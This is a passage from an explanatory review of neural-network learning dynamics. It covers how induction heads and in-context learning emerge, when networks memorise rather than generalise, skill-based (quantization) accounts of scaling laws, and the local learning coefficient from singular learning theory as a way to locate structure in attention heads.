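In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) reproduced these effects with random vectors instead of drawings, in a network with two attention layers of one head each, followed by a small classifier. He suggests that the network learns both solutions at once, at different speeds, until one of them removes the error and leaves little to train the other. More classes slow down memorisation, and more copies of an item in the context speed up in-context learning. With a skewed distribution of classes, the network memorises the common ones, while errors on the rare ones continue to train it to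 use the context.

In-context accuracy first rose slowly and then jumped. During the slow phase, the network learned to guess one of the 8 labels in the context instead of any of the 32 possible labels, which raises the chance of success from about 3 to 12.5 per cent. The two attention patterns of an induction head appeared together when accuracy jumped.

Reddy then replaced the attention layers with a model that has only two adjustable numbers, b and a. The first controls how strongly each token attends to the one before it. The token at position i gives its predecessor a share

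e^b / (e^b + i − 1)

of its attention. For the tenth token, this share is 0.10 at b = 0 and 0.86 at b = 4. The second number, a, controls how strongly the final item attends to tokens that carry a copy of a similar item.

Neither a nor b helps much without the other, as with the two layers of Saxe and colleagues' linear network. If a is zero, changing b has no effect on the answer. If b is zero, the copies are averages of everything that came before, so raising a helps only a little. Reddy traces the jump to three nested scores that the network learns in sequence.

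With the classifier attached, the two-parameter model reproduced the effects of the data as well as the jump. An earlier version had a third parameter, which let the final item attend to labels in general, as the real network did in the slow phase. Fixing that parameter at zero didn't prevent the jump, so attending to labels in general isn't a necessary first step.

Reddy's model is hard to assign to one tradition. Its two numbers describe parts of a circuit, but it can predict learning curves because it leaves out almost everything else about the weights. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly reduces the whole course of a simplified transformer's training to 19 numbers. Three of them account for the induction head, which takes longer to form when the context is longer.

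*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) is closer to statistical physics. It averages over all possible weights and describes the copying head in the first layer with two quantities that measure the competition between uniform attention and attention to the previous token. The loss drops discontinuously at about 300 training examples with the usual softmax attention, but the behaviour is qualitatively different with linear attention. Like Rubin and colleagues' theory of grokking, this theory describes what happens as the amount of training data increases and doesn't give the number of training steps.

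### Simpler predictors come first

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that had to learn probabilities, rather than exact repetitions, from the context. Each training sequence came from a new Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chains usually had two or three states.

Take the sequence B A B B A B A B. There are three ways to predict the next letter:

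- A uniform predictor gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each.
- A unigram predictor counts letters. Three of the eight are A, so it gives A about 0.38.
- A bigram predictor counts what followed earlier occurrences of the current letter. B was followed by A three times and by B once. If all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate for A is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) ≈ 0.67.

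Two-layer transformers went through these predictors in order. Their loss fell quickly to the level of the unigram predictor, stayed almost flat for a long time and then dropped close to the best possible value. By the end, the first layer attended to the previous token, and the second attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Together, the two layers formed an induction head that counts all earlier matches. The loss of one-layer transformers never dropped a second time.

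The unigram stage seems to delay learning of the bigram solution. When Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains in which letter frequencies carry no information, the plateau was much shorter and the networks learned the bigram solution faster, even when tested on the original chains.

They explain this with a reduced model that keeps only how strongly the first layer attends to each distance back and the second layer's table of which letters match. At the start, gradient descent pushes the second layer towards the right table but gives the first layer no useful information about the right distance. It mostly pushes the first layer towards the current token, which amounts to counting letters while the table is undeveloped. The first layer learns to look one token back only after the second layer has begun to align with the right table.

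The calculation also led to the prediction that, before the model reaches the solution, the first layer should favour looking back by any odd number of tokens, although only looking back one token is useful. In a chain with two states, the correlation between tokens n steps apart is proportional to λⁿ, where λ is positive in some chains and negative in others. Looking back d tokens to predict one token ahead gives a signal of order λ^(d+1). Averaged over chains, this signal largely cancels when d is even but not when d is odd. Edelman and colleagues found the odd-number pattern in real transformers shortly before the second drop in loss.

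The reduced model spent much less time at the unigram stage than the transformers did, if it stopped there at all, so it explains the order of learning better than the length of the plateau. Stages also appear on other tasks. When the next letter depended on the previous two, transformers with three heads per layer went from uniform to unigram, then bigram, then trigram prediction. Hoogland and colleagues found stages in transformers trained on language and tracked them with the local learning coefficient. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), a network that must infer the task from examples first ignores the context, then uses only the labels in it, which gives about 75 per cent accuracy, and finally uses whole item-label pairs.

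### Choosing between memorising and generalising

Edelman and colleagues assumed unlimited data, as *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, so their transformers never had a fixed set of chains to memorise. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, instead trained transformers on a fixed number D of tasks and asked which of two strategies the models followed.

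One kind of task was to predict draws from an urn. Suppose training uses two urns, one with 90 per cent red balls and the other with 20 per cent, and the context shows red, red, blue. A memorising predictor, M, has stored the proportions of both urns. It calculates a probability of 0.72 that the draws come from the first one, and predicts red with probability 0.70. A generalising predictor, G, starts by treating all mixtures as equally likely and predicts red with probability (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.60. M does better than G on the training urns, but badly on an urn that was not in training.

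The transformers' predictions were usually close to one of these two. They resembled M when there were few tasks and G when there were many. With an intermediate number of tasks, they started near G and later moved to M. This is the fading that Chan and colleagues had seen, which researchers now call transience.

Wurgaft and colleagues model the network as a weighted average of the two predictors, σ(η)M + (1 − σ(η))G, where σ(η) = 1/(1 + e^(−η)). After N training steps,

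η = γN^(1−α)(L_G − L_M) − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

L_G and L_M are the average losses of the two predictors on the training tasks. K_G and K_M are their complexities. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate these by compressing the code and data needed to run each predictor and measuring the compressed size. M has to store every task, so K_M grows with D.

Early in training, the second term dominates, so η is negative and the network behaves like G. The first term grows with N because M fits the training tasks better, and the network switches to M when η passes zero. With more tasks, M needs more storage, so the switch comes later.

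In Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, both circuits could fit the training data perfectly, so the network eventually relied on the more efficient one. Here the memorising predictor has a lower training loss, which eventually outweighs its greater complexity.

The formula has three free parameters: α sets how quickly the evidence from training accumulates, γ scales that evidence, and β sets how heavily complexity counts. Without using the transformer's weights, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted all three to its outputs at some combinations of N and D, then compared the predictions with its outputs at both those combinations and others.

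| Task | Measure of fit to the transformer's predictions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² (share of variation explained) | 0.97 |
| Classification | Agreement | 0.92 |
| Urns | Rank correlation | 0.97 |

That is a very good fit for three parameters, particularly since one set of values covered snapshots from 11 training runs. Setting η to zero in the formula also gives the time of the switch, N, which is proportional to the ratio of the complexity term to the difference in loss, raised to the power 1/(1 − α). If α were 0.5, doubling that ratio would quadruple the time. The measured time did grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks, although the last two switches departed from the predicted curve.

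The fit is weaker evidence about mechanism than it appears from the numbers. Wurgaft and colleagues could write down M and G because they had designed the tasks, but nobody knows the corresponding predictors for ordinary text. Their account also starts after the network has learned both strategies, so it doesn't explain how either first appears. Their complexity estimate accounts for how hard a program is for a transformer to implement only by adjusting β. To match the greater memorisation in wider networks, for example, β had to fall as width increased.

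*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) offers a rival explanation for the effect of the number of tasks. It attributes the effect to differences in how fast networks learn the two solutions, in line with Reddy's suggestion. Even if a theory matches a network's outputs well, that doesn't show whether the network favors the simpler solution or just learns it faster.

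### Predictions under intervention

| Change | Result | Account that predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the induction heads from a small model | In-context learning falls sharply | Induction circuit |
| Mix the previous token into the keys | One-layer models learn in context, and deeper ones do so earlier | Induction circuit |
| Use more bursty data or more classes | More in-context learning, less memorisation | Reddy's two-parameter model |
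| Remove the information in letter frequencies | The bigram solution forms sooner | Edelman and colleagues' reduced model |
| Train on more tasks | The generalising strategy lasts longer | Bayesian account |
| Train longer on a moderate number of tasks | The network switches from generalising to memorising | Bayesian account |

Some of these successes were stronger tests than others. Reddy built his model after Chan and colleagues had reported the effects of the data, so reproducing those effects was a weaker test than making a new prediction. The odd-number pattern reported by Edelman and colleagues and the growth in switching time found by Wurgaft and colleagues are harder to reproduce by adjusting a model afterwards.

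We cannot predict the effect of removing a head from the Bayesian account, because M and G describe outputs and could each depend on many parts of the network or share the same ones. The induction circuit stays the same when the training set includes more tasks, so we cannot tell from its description when the network will stop relying on it. An experimenter could connect the two accounts by ablating heads in a network close to the switch. If separate heads carry out the two strategies, removing those that generalise should push the outputs towards M. If the strategies share heads, the same ablation should damage both.

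## Smooth loss curves as sums of discrete skills

Induction heads form within a short window of training and leave a visible bump in the loss. Otherwise, a language model's loss falls smoothly, both during training and as models get larger. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this smooth curve is an average over very many small jumps. On this hypothesis, a network's knowledge consists of indivisible pieces called quanta, which can be facts, algorithms or other basic skills. The network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. If this is right, scaling laws follow from how often a network needs the circuit for each quantum.

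### From skill frequencies to exponents

Suppose that each example needs one skill, and rank the skills from most to least used. The k-th skill is needed in a share of examples

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where the constant ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to 1. Let b be the loss on an example before the network learns the skill it needs, and a the loss afterwards. A network with the n most used skills then has an excess loss of

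L_n − a = (b − a) Σ_{k>n} p_k ≈ (b − a) n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1))

because the sum of k^(−(α+1)) beyond n is close to the integral n^(−α)/α.

To get a law for model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. The number of skills n is then proportional to the number of parameters N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α).

For data, they assume that the network must see at least τ examples of a skill to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D·p_k examples of the k-th skill, so the last skill the network can learn, the n-th, satisfies D·p_n = τ. This gives n ∝ D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). They get the same exponent for training steps by assuming that the time to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p_k.

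If α is 0.5, the 100 most used skills leave about 8 per cent of examples uncovered, and the 10,000 most used leave about 0.8 per cent. A hundredfold increase in skills therefore cuts the excess loss tenfold. That reduction requires 100 times as many parameters but 1,000 times as much data, because the remaining skills are rare and the data exponent is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3.

The result doesn't require a and b to be the same for every skill. For example, if the starting loss is higher for rarer skills, the formula can gain a term proportional to n^(−α) log n, but the curve is still close to a power law. The model also suggests a way to forecast abilities, since a skill's frequency in the training text would determine roughly when a network learns it.

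### Five hundred parity problems

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on multitask sparse parity. Each input has 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 is a 1, and its position selects one of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network must determine whether three particular bits of the other 100 contain an odd or even number of 1s. It has to learn from examples which three bits matter, out of 161,700 possible sets. The subtask frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4.

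In networks with one hidden layer, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, usually earlier for more common subtasks. The mean loss fell roughly as a power law in model size, data and training steps.

The predicted exponents were less accurate. For training steps, the theory gives 0.4/1.4 ≈ 0.29, but Michaud and colleagues measured 0.45. They explain the gap by noting that the network learned rare subtasks faster than the theory assumes, in a time proportional to p_k^(−0.81) instead of p_k^(−1). Using that scaling in the derivation raises the exponent only to about 0.35, so there must be another cause. One candidate is the limited number of subtasks. In an infinite list with α = 0.4, about half of the loss remaining after the first 100 skills would come from skills beyond the 500th, which this task doesn't have.

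The data exponent was also well above the prediction when α was small. Michaud and colleagues suspect they stopped training before the networks had learned all the subtasks they could. When they counted subtasks learned after that point, the number grew with the data roughly as predicted.

They built this task to satisfy their hypothesis, so the experiment shows that discrete skills can produce a smooth power law, but not that this happens in language models.

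### Language models, one token at a time

Michaud and colleagues measured the losses of seven Pythia language models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, on about 10 million tokens. The mean loss of the six smallest fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083. They left the largest model out of the fit because it did not follow the curve.

On the parity task, a network has either solved a subtask or not, so its losses cluster around two values. The language models' losses did not cluster this way. Losses near zero were the most common, and larger models predicted more tokens almost perfectly, but most of the mean loss came from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits.

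The loss on some tokens dropped sharply between one model size and the next, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call the first kind of token monogenic, by analogy with traits that depend on a single gene, and the second polygenic. Under their hypothesis, a gradual curve means several skills help to predict the same token.

The hypothesis is hard to refute because enough small steps can reproduce any gradual curve. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also note that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they trained only one model of each size. Each size was also about 2.6 times the previous one on average, so even a real drop that looks sharp might be gradual at the sizes in between.

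They looked for the skills by comparing gradients. If a network uses the same parts to predict two tokens, changing those parts should affect both predictions, so the two gradients should point in similar directions. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted correctly and confidently, and grouped them by the angles between their gradients. Many of the 400 groups had a recognisable theme, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Most groups contained predictions of the same token, usually for similar reasons.

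If these groups are skills, their sizes should follow the assumed frequency law. With α = 0.083, a log-log plot of size against rank should have a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was about −1.24, and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. When they tested the method on sparse parity, where the true slope was −1.4, they got about −1.1. An error that large would make the Pythia result compatible with any α from zero to about 0.5.

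The expected slope is also uncertain. The derivation applies to excess loss, meaning loss above an irreducible floor, but the exponent of 0.083 comes from a fit that omits the floor, which lowers the exponent. The grouping is therefore better evidence that the model has recognisable skills than that the frequencies of those skills explain its scaling law.

### Models that predict different exponents

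Michaud and colleagues assumed that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived this from gradient descent. Their model has a separate pair of weights for each parity problem. It follows the S-shaped curves of Saxe and colleagues, but with the training time T multiplied by the skill's frequency p_k, so a skill that is half as common takes twice as long to learn.

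This leads to the same exponents for parameters, data and time as the quantization model, plus one for compute. If compute C is the number of parameters N times the training time T, the best training time is just long enough to learn the N-th skill. That time grows as N^(α+1), so C grows as N^(α+2) and the excess loss falls as C^(−α/(α+2)). With α = 0.5, cutting the excess loss tenfold takes 100 times as many parameters and 1,000 times as long, which is 100,000 times the compute.

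Nam and colleagues calibrated the model on a real network, which learned 22 times more slowly than the basic model and needed about 800 examples and four hidden neurons for each skill. The calibrated model predicted when the network would begin to learn each skill, but the network took longer than predicted to perfect it because the neurons that shared the skill learned at different speeds. In a transformer, the time at which the k-th skill began to appear also grew roughly as k^(α+1).

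The optimiser can change these exponents. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two parity problems, one ten times as common as the other. The network took only about twice as long to learn the rarer problem, and progressed rapidly on it only after it had finished learning the common one. They call this the Domino effect.

The explanation concerns optimisers that adjust the step size for each parameter. The simplest, SignGD, uses only the sign of each gradient entry. If the common skill contributes 0.9 to an entry and the rare skill contributes −0.1, the sum is 0.8 and the step follows the common skill alone. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's contribution disappears and the rare skill determines the sign, so the rare skill takes no longer to learn than the common one. Adam, a widely used optimiser that includes SignGD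 as a special case, falls between SignGD and ordinary gradient descent in simulations.

In the Domino model, the network learns skills strictly one after another, each taking the same number of steps. The number of skills learned is then proportional to the number of steps, so the step exponent is α instead of α/(α+1). But a strict order requires each skill to be much more common than the next. With α = 0.5, the 100th skill is only 1.5 per cent more common than the 101st, and the rare skills determine the scaling law. In simulations, Liu and colleagues saw a clear Domino effect only when frequencies fell steeply, and only for the first few skills.

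Another of their models, the Geometry model, drops the assumption that each skill has its own parameters and instead represents each skill as a direction in parameter space. When there are more skills than parameters, these directions must overlap, so learning one skill can help or hinder another. In simulations with 1,000 skills, the loss fell faster with model size than the quantization model predicts. When skill frequencies were proportional to 1/k, which corresponds to α = 0, the parameter exponent was about 0.34, close to the one measured for Chinchilla, whereas the quantization and Domino models both give zero. The match could be a coincidence, because the frequencies of language skills are unknown.

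Superposition in activation space could also produce a power law, even if larger networks learn no new skills. In a network of width m, the squared cosine between two random directions in activation space averages 1/m. If the network represents many more features than it has dimensions, and its excess loss comes mainly from interference between those features, doubling the width halves the excess loss. When depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows roughly as m³, so the parameter exponent would be about 1/3 regardless of the skill frequencies. If width alone set the amount of interference, deep and narrow transformers should do much worse than shallow and wide ones with the same number of parameters. However, Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's shape hardly affects its loss when the number of parameters is fixed.

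Rare skills may also be harder to learn. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) assumes that the number of parameters needed for the k-th skill grows as k^(δ_P) and the number of examples as k^(δ_D). When both exponents are zero, the paper's formulas reduce to those of the quantization model.

| Model | Parameter exponent | Data or step exponent | Values at α = 0.5 |
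|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization model | α | α/(α+1) | 0.50 and 0.33 |
| Solvable model with paired weights | α | α/(α+1) | 0.50 and 0.33 |
| Domino model | α | α | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Geometry model | Above α in simulations | Depends on the optimiser | No formula |
| Quanta with rising costs | α/(1+δ_P) | α/(1+α+δ_D) | 0.25 and 0.20 if both δs are 1 |

Measurements on language models don't clearly favour any of these. The Chinchilla parameter exponent is 0.34, from which the quantization model predicts a data exponent of about 0.25, fairly close to the published 0.28. But the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. The Domino model then predicts 0.35 for data, much closer than the quantization model's 0.26. Liu and colleagues cite the refit in support of the Domino model, but don't claim that the model fully describes scaling.

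By contrast, the step exponents Michaud and colleagues measured for Pythia were closer to the quantization model's prediction than to the Domino model's. They were between 0.037 and 0.06, while the quantization model predicts 0.077 and the Domino model 0.083. On the parity task with the best Adam settings, the exponents Liu and colleagues measured tended to fall between the two models' predictions.

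### Changes hidden by the average

Minniti and colleagues measured how much averaging can hide sudden changes. They trained a network on 64 parity problems with different frequencies and tracked the loss on each. The individual losses dropped sharply at different times, but their weighted average fell gradually, with a transition 22.6 times as long as that of the median problem.

Some of their tasks needed two skills. The answer was 0 if two separate parities were both 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned only one of the parities can answer with certainty when that parity is 0, which is half the time, and has to guess in the other half, so its average loss should be half a bit. On one such task, the loss levelled off near half a bit and then fell sharply when the network learned the second parity. The polygenic explanation of gradual curves predicts such plateaus, but here Minniti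 and colleagues knew the component skills in advance.

Michaud and colleagues had treated skills as independent, though they suggested that some might depend on others. Minniti and colleagues propose that a network next learns the available skill with the highest ratio

p/κ

where p is the share of examples that need the skill and κ measures how hard it is to learn given the skills the network already has. In one experiment, learning a simpler parent skill first made a more complex child skill easier to learn. When the child was only slightly more common in training than the parent, the network learned the parent first. When it was five times as common, the network usually learned the child directly. The order of learning is therefore not a fixed property of the skills.

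They then looked for skills in a transformer that had learned to turn numerals such as 346 into English words. From its gradients at successive points in training, they identified 13 candidate skills and used them to build a smaller model with 35.7 per cent of the transformer's parameters. The smaller model made the same top prediction as the transformer 84.7 per cent of the time. The candidate skills developed in visible steps, which the fitting procedure did not require. The procedure required each skill to be either needed or not needed for a given prediction, so the results don't independently support that part of the theory.

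Neither experiment used natural language. For evidence from language models, Minniti and colleagues cite *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2026), by Kangaslahti and colleagues. As Minniti and colleagues summarise it, measuring the loss separately for different groups of examples reveals sudden improvements that the mean loss hides. They also warn that a sudden improvement on a task doesn't show whether the network acquired one reusable skill or several partial ones.

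A model can also make progress while its loss stays flat. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and finding shortest paths in graphs. As training compute increased, the best loss on six of the tasks at first fell slowly or not at all, then fell much faster.

Naidu and colleagues used linear probes, simple models trained to read a quantity from a network's activations, such as the carry bit in addition. Probes could read the carry for early positions before the loss fell, and did so better than probes on a network with random weights. The researchers call such features quiet. To check whether the network used the carry, they removed its direction from the activations of a network that had learned 16-bit addition. The loss rose from less than one billionth to 0.03, while removing a random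 direction had almost no effect.

Other features gave less consistent results. Removing the information about the next bit of the first number had no effect on 16-bit addition, but raised the loss to 0.79 on 32-bit addition. Many quiet features became harder to read after the loss fell, perhaps because the networks had switched to other representations. Since the addition networks in the ablation test had already learned the task, the test doesn't show what the carry feature did during the plateau.

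These findings suggest that a network can have part of a skill. A sudden drop in loss may be the last step in a gradual process, as it was in the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied, where the circuit formed over thousands of epochs before test accuracy rose.

### Jumps that come from the choice of metric

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many apparent jumps in ability are artefacts of how researchers score the models. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, smooth progress on each token produces a steep rise in the score:

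| Chance of getting each token right | Average loss per token if the model gives the right token this probability | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |

This is a good reason to distrust a jump in exact-answer accuracy, but a weaker objection to the experiments above. Michaud, Naidu and Minniti and their colleagues all measured cross-entropy loss, which reflects partial improvements in the probability of the correct answer. That loss still drops abruptly on individual parity problems.

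But parity is a special case because partial progress doesn't lower the loss. A network that has identified two of the three relevant bits still predicts no better than chance, because the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its loss therefore stays at one bit. Many language skills improve predictions even when partly learned, since rough information about the topic already makes some words more likely than others. Parity experiments may therefore exaggerate how often networks acquire skills suddenly.

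A benchmark score can also improve smoothly when the underlying skills are discrete. Michaud and colleagues point out that the score would rise gradually if the skills the benchmark needs are spread widely over the frequency ranking, and suddenly if they are close together in it.

### Why a power law doesn't show that circuits are discrete

Even a perfect power law in the mean loss wouldn't confirm the quantization model, because gradual learning can produce the same curve. Suppose that the loss on each skill fades as e^(−p_kt), where t is training time, instead of dropping at one moment. The excess loss is then proportional to

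Σ_k p_k e^(−p_kt)

With p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)), this sum also falls as t^(−α/(α+1)) at long times, the same exponent that Michaud and colleagues derived for sudden learning, because in both cases a skill's progress depends only on the product p_kt. With α = 0.5, training 1,000 times longer brings the skill of rank 100 × k to the point that the skill of rank k had reached before. The excess loss falls tenfold, whatever the shape of the individual learning curves.

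Kernel methods trained by gradient descent can follow this gradual version, with eigenfunctions in place of skills. Their features are fixed, so they can produce the power law without forming circuits. Power-law frequencies aren't essential either, because Barkeshli and colleagues found power-law scaling on random sequences without them.

Researchers could get better evidence by tracking the loss on particular groups of examples over several training runs, with snapshots close enough together to distinguish a jump from a steep slope. They would then have to find the parts of the network responsible for each drop in loss. If a drop comes from a new circuit, ablating that circuit should raise the loss on those examples to about its earlier level and have little effect on the others. Olsson and colleagues came close to running this test for one skill when they ablated induction heads in small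 attention-only models.

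## Statistical-physics measurements that locate internal structure

Ablation can confirm that a particular attention head matters, but researchers first have to decide which heads to test. Some use aggregate measurements to decide, but not all of these measurements help. In *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks*, Li (2025) treats each neuron as a spin and the trained weights as interactions, as in Hopfield's model. Li draws 1,000 random states at each of several temperatures and measures how much they overlap. At low temperatures, the states overlap more for trained networks than for random ones. The result is a single curve for the whole network, so it can't show which neurons are responsible. Researchers need a quantity they can measure separately for each part of the network, and singular learning theory provides one.

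### Fit and complexity

Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for Bayesian learning, in which the data give every setting of the weights a probability instead of selecting one setting. How much probability a region of weight space receives depends on how well its weights fit the data and how many of them fit well. Watanabe combined the two in a free energy F, which is lower for regions with more probability. For n examples, leaving out smaller terms,

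F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the lowest loss in the region and λ, the learning coefficient, measures the complexity of the solution there.

Suppose that a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 30. With 1,000 examples, the complex solution's better fit lowers its free energy by 10 relative to the simple one, but its higher λ raises it by 138. The two effects balance at about 20,000 examples, where the more probable solution switches abruptly. With 19,000 examples the simple solution is about 1,100 times as probable as the complex one, but with 21,000 the complex one is more than 50,000 times as probable.

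Wurgaft and colleagues weighed loss against complexity in a similar way, but measured complexity by the compressed size of a program. Here it comes from the shape of the loss. Close to a solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ as ε gets smaller. With a single parameter w:

- If the loss is w², it stays below ε while w is between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
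- If the loss is w⁴, the range is from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

To keep the loss within ε = 0.0001 of its minimum, w has to be within 0.01 of zero if the loss is w², but only within 0.1 if the loss is w⁴. The flatter loss requires less precision, so it counts as less complex. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. Its curvature at zero is zero, as it is for a parameter with loss w⁴, so the Hessian can't distinguish the two.

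Parameters can also share a constraint. The loss (u + v)² has two parameters but λ = 1/2, because raising u and lowering v by the same amount does not change the loss.

### Estimating the coefficient near a trained solution

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Edmund Lau and colleagues instead proposed taking random samples near the trained weights w\* and seeing how much the loss rises. The sampler should draw weights w with probability proportional to

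exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²)

where β sets how strongly it favours low loss and γ how closely it stays to w\*. The estimated local learning coefficient is

λ̂ = nβ(average L(w) − L(w\*))

Without the γ term, the average loss is 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, so the formula gives the correct values of 1/2 and 1/4. In practice, researchers draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise.

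The γ term makes the estimate depend on the sampler. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, calculate that for a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature μ contributes

½ · nβμ/(nβμ + γ)

A direction therefore contributes close to 1/2 only if nβμ is much larger than γ. Suppose that one head has 10 directions with nβμ = 100, and another has 100 directions with nβμ = 1. At γ = 1, their estimates are about 5 and 25. At γ = 100, they are 2.5 and about 0.5, so the first head now has the larger estimate.

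Experiments show the same sensitivity. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) found a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimates for a single trained model, and warns that too small a step size can leave the estimate near zero. There is also little theory for choosing the right settings. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), existing results about this sampler rest on assumptions that don't typically hold for neural networks.

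### Developmental stages

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, without ordinary neurons. They placed a boundary wherever the coefficient briefly stopped changing, which gave five stages, and then looked for what else had changed in each:

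1. The model learned which tokens tend to follow the current one.
2. It began to use the positions of tokens and learned common longer phrases.
3. Previous-token heads formed.
4. Induction heads formed, and in-context learning improved.
5. Training converged.

The other transformer had about 50,000 parameters and had to infer a linear rule from examples in its context. It first learned the best answer that ignores the context, then learned to use the context, and finally specialised in the kinds of problem it saw in training. The stages were similar in runs with different random seeds. Hessian statistics didn't show clear boundaries between the stages.

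Hoogland and colleagues set the boundaries from the coefficient alone, so their method didn't guarantee a match with the induction circuit. But they chose which behaviours and heads to compare with the boundaries, and Olsson and colleagues had already shown what to expect in this kind of model. The 2025 published version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, calls the result "suggestive evidence" of a link.

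The free energy formula describes how Bayesian probability shifts as the number of examples grows, but these stages occur as gradient descent takes more steps, so the formula doesn't directly explain them. Hoogland and colleagues call the connection an analogy. They support it by citing experiments on small autoencoders in which Bayesian learning and gradient descent both jumped between ways of encoding the data, with sudden changes in the estimated coefficient.

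The difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning is a serious problem for explaining why a network moves to a new stage. It matters less for the measurement, because the loss around a solution has the same shape however training reached it. But the coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates when γ is large enough, but a larger γ also influences the result more.

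### Coefficients for single attention heads

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) locates changes within the network by varying the weights of one head at a time while holding all other weights fixed. It plots each head's coefficient over training in the same kind of two-layer language model, which has 16 heads.

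A standard clustering method sorted these curves into groups that matched the heads' types. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues had separately identified previous-token, current-token and induction heads by their behaviour. They called the rest multigram heads, because ablating them mostly harmed the prediction of common token sequences. In the second layer, coefficients tended to be higher for heads that had memorised more sequences and lower for heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching. Grouping the heads confidently required the whole curves, not just their final values.

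The coefficient also depends on the text used to measure the loss. The two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. Ablating this head most worsened the model's predictions on repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters. The sequences most affected by ablating the other head were less syntactic.

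The method also led the researchers to a circuit they hadn't known about. They measured the coefficients on a one-layer model's output, which contains only simple sequences. On this text, the coefficients of the first layer's multigram heads fell late in training, although ablation suggested that these heads had predicted token sequences all along. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues guessed that the heads had begun to pass information to the second layer instead.

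They tested this with path patching on a second-layer head that closes brackets. When brackets were nested, replacing the first-layer multigram heads' input to this head with its average raised the loss, starting at about the expected point in training. Without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training. This is the best evidence here that the coefficient can lead researchers to an unknown circuit. But the model has only 16 heads, few enough to examine by hand, so the result doesn't show that the method would save work in a large model.

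Wang, Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check the estimates against true values in transformers. They expect the order of the heads to be right even if the values are wrong. The example with γ shows that the order is not guaranteed to be right, but the agreement with ablation and path patching supports their main conclusions.

### Measuring each head's response to a change in the data

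Physicists often study a material by applying a weak magnetic field and measuring how strongly the material responds, which they call its susceptibility. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, apply the idea to a network by slightly changing the data. If q is the original distribution of text and q′ is, for example, computer code, the mixture is

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

For each head C, they define φ_C as the rise in loss when only that head's weights move away from their trained values. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ_C changes as h increases from zero, divided by nβ. It equals

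χ = −Cov(φ_C, ΔL)

where ΔL is the loss on q′ minus the loss on q, and the covariance is taken over the sampled weights. Nobody has to retrain the network on the mixture, because random variation in the weights already contains the information about the response.

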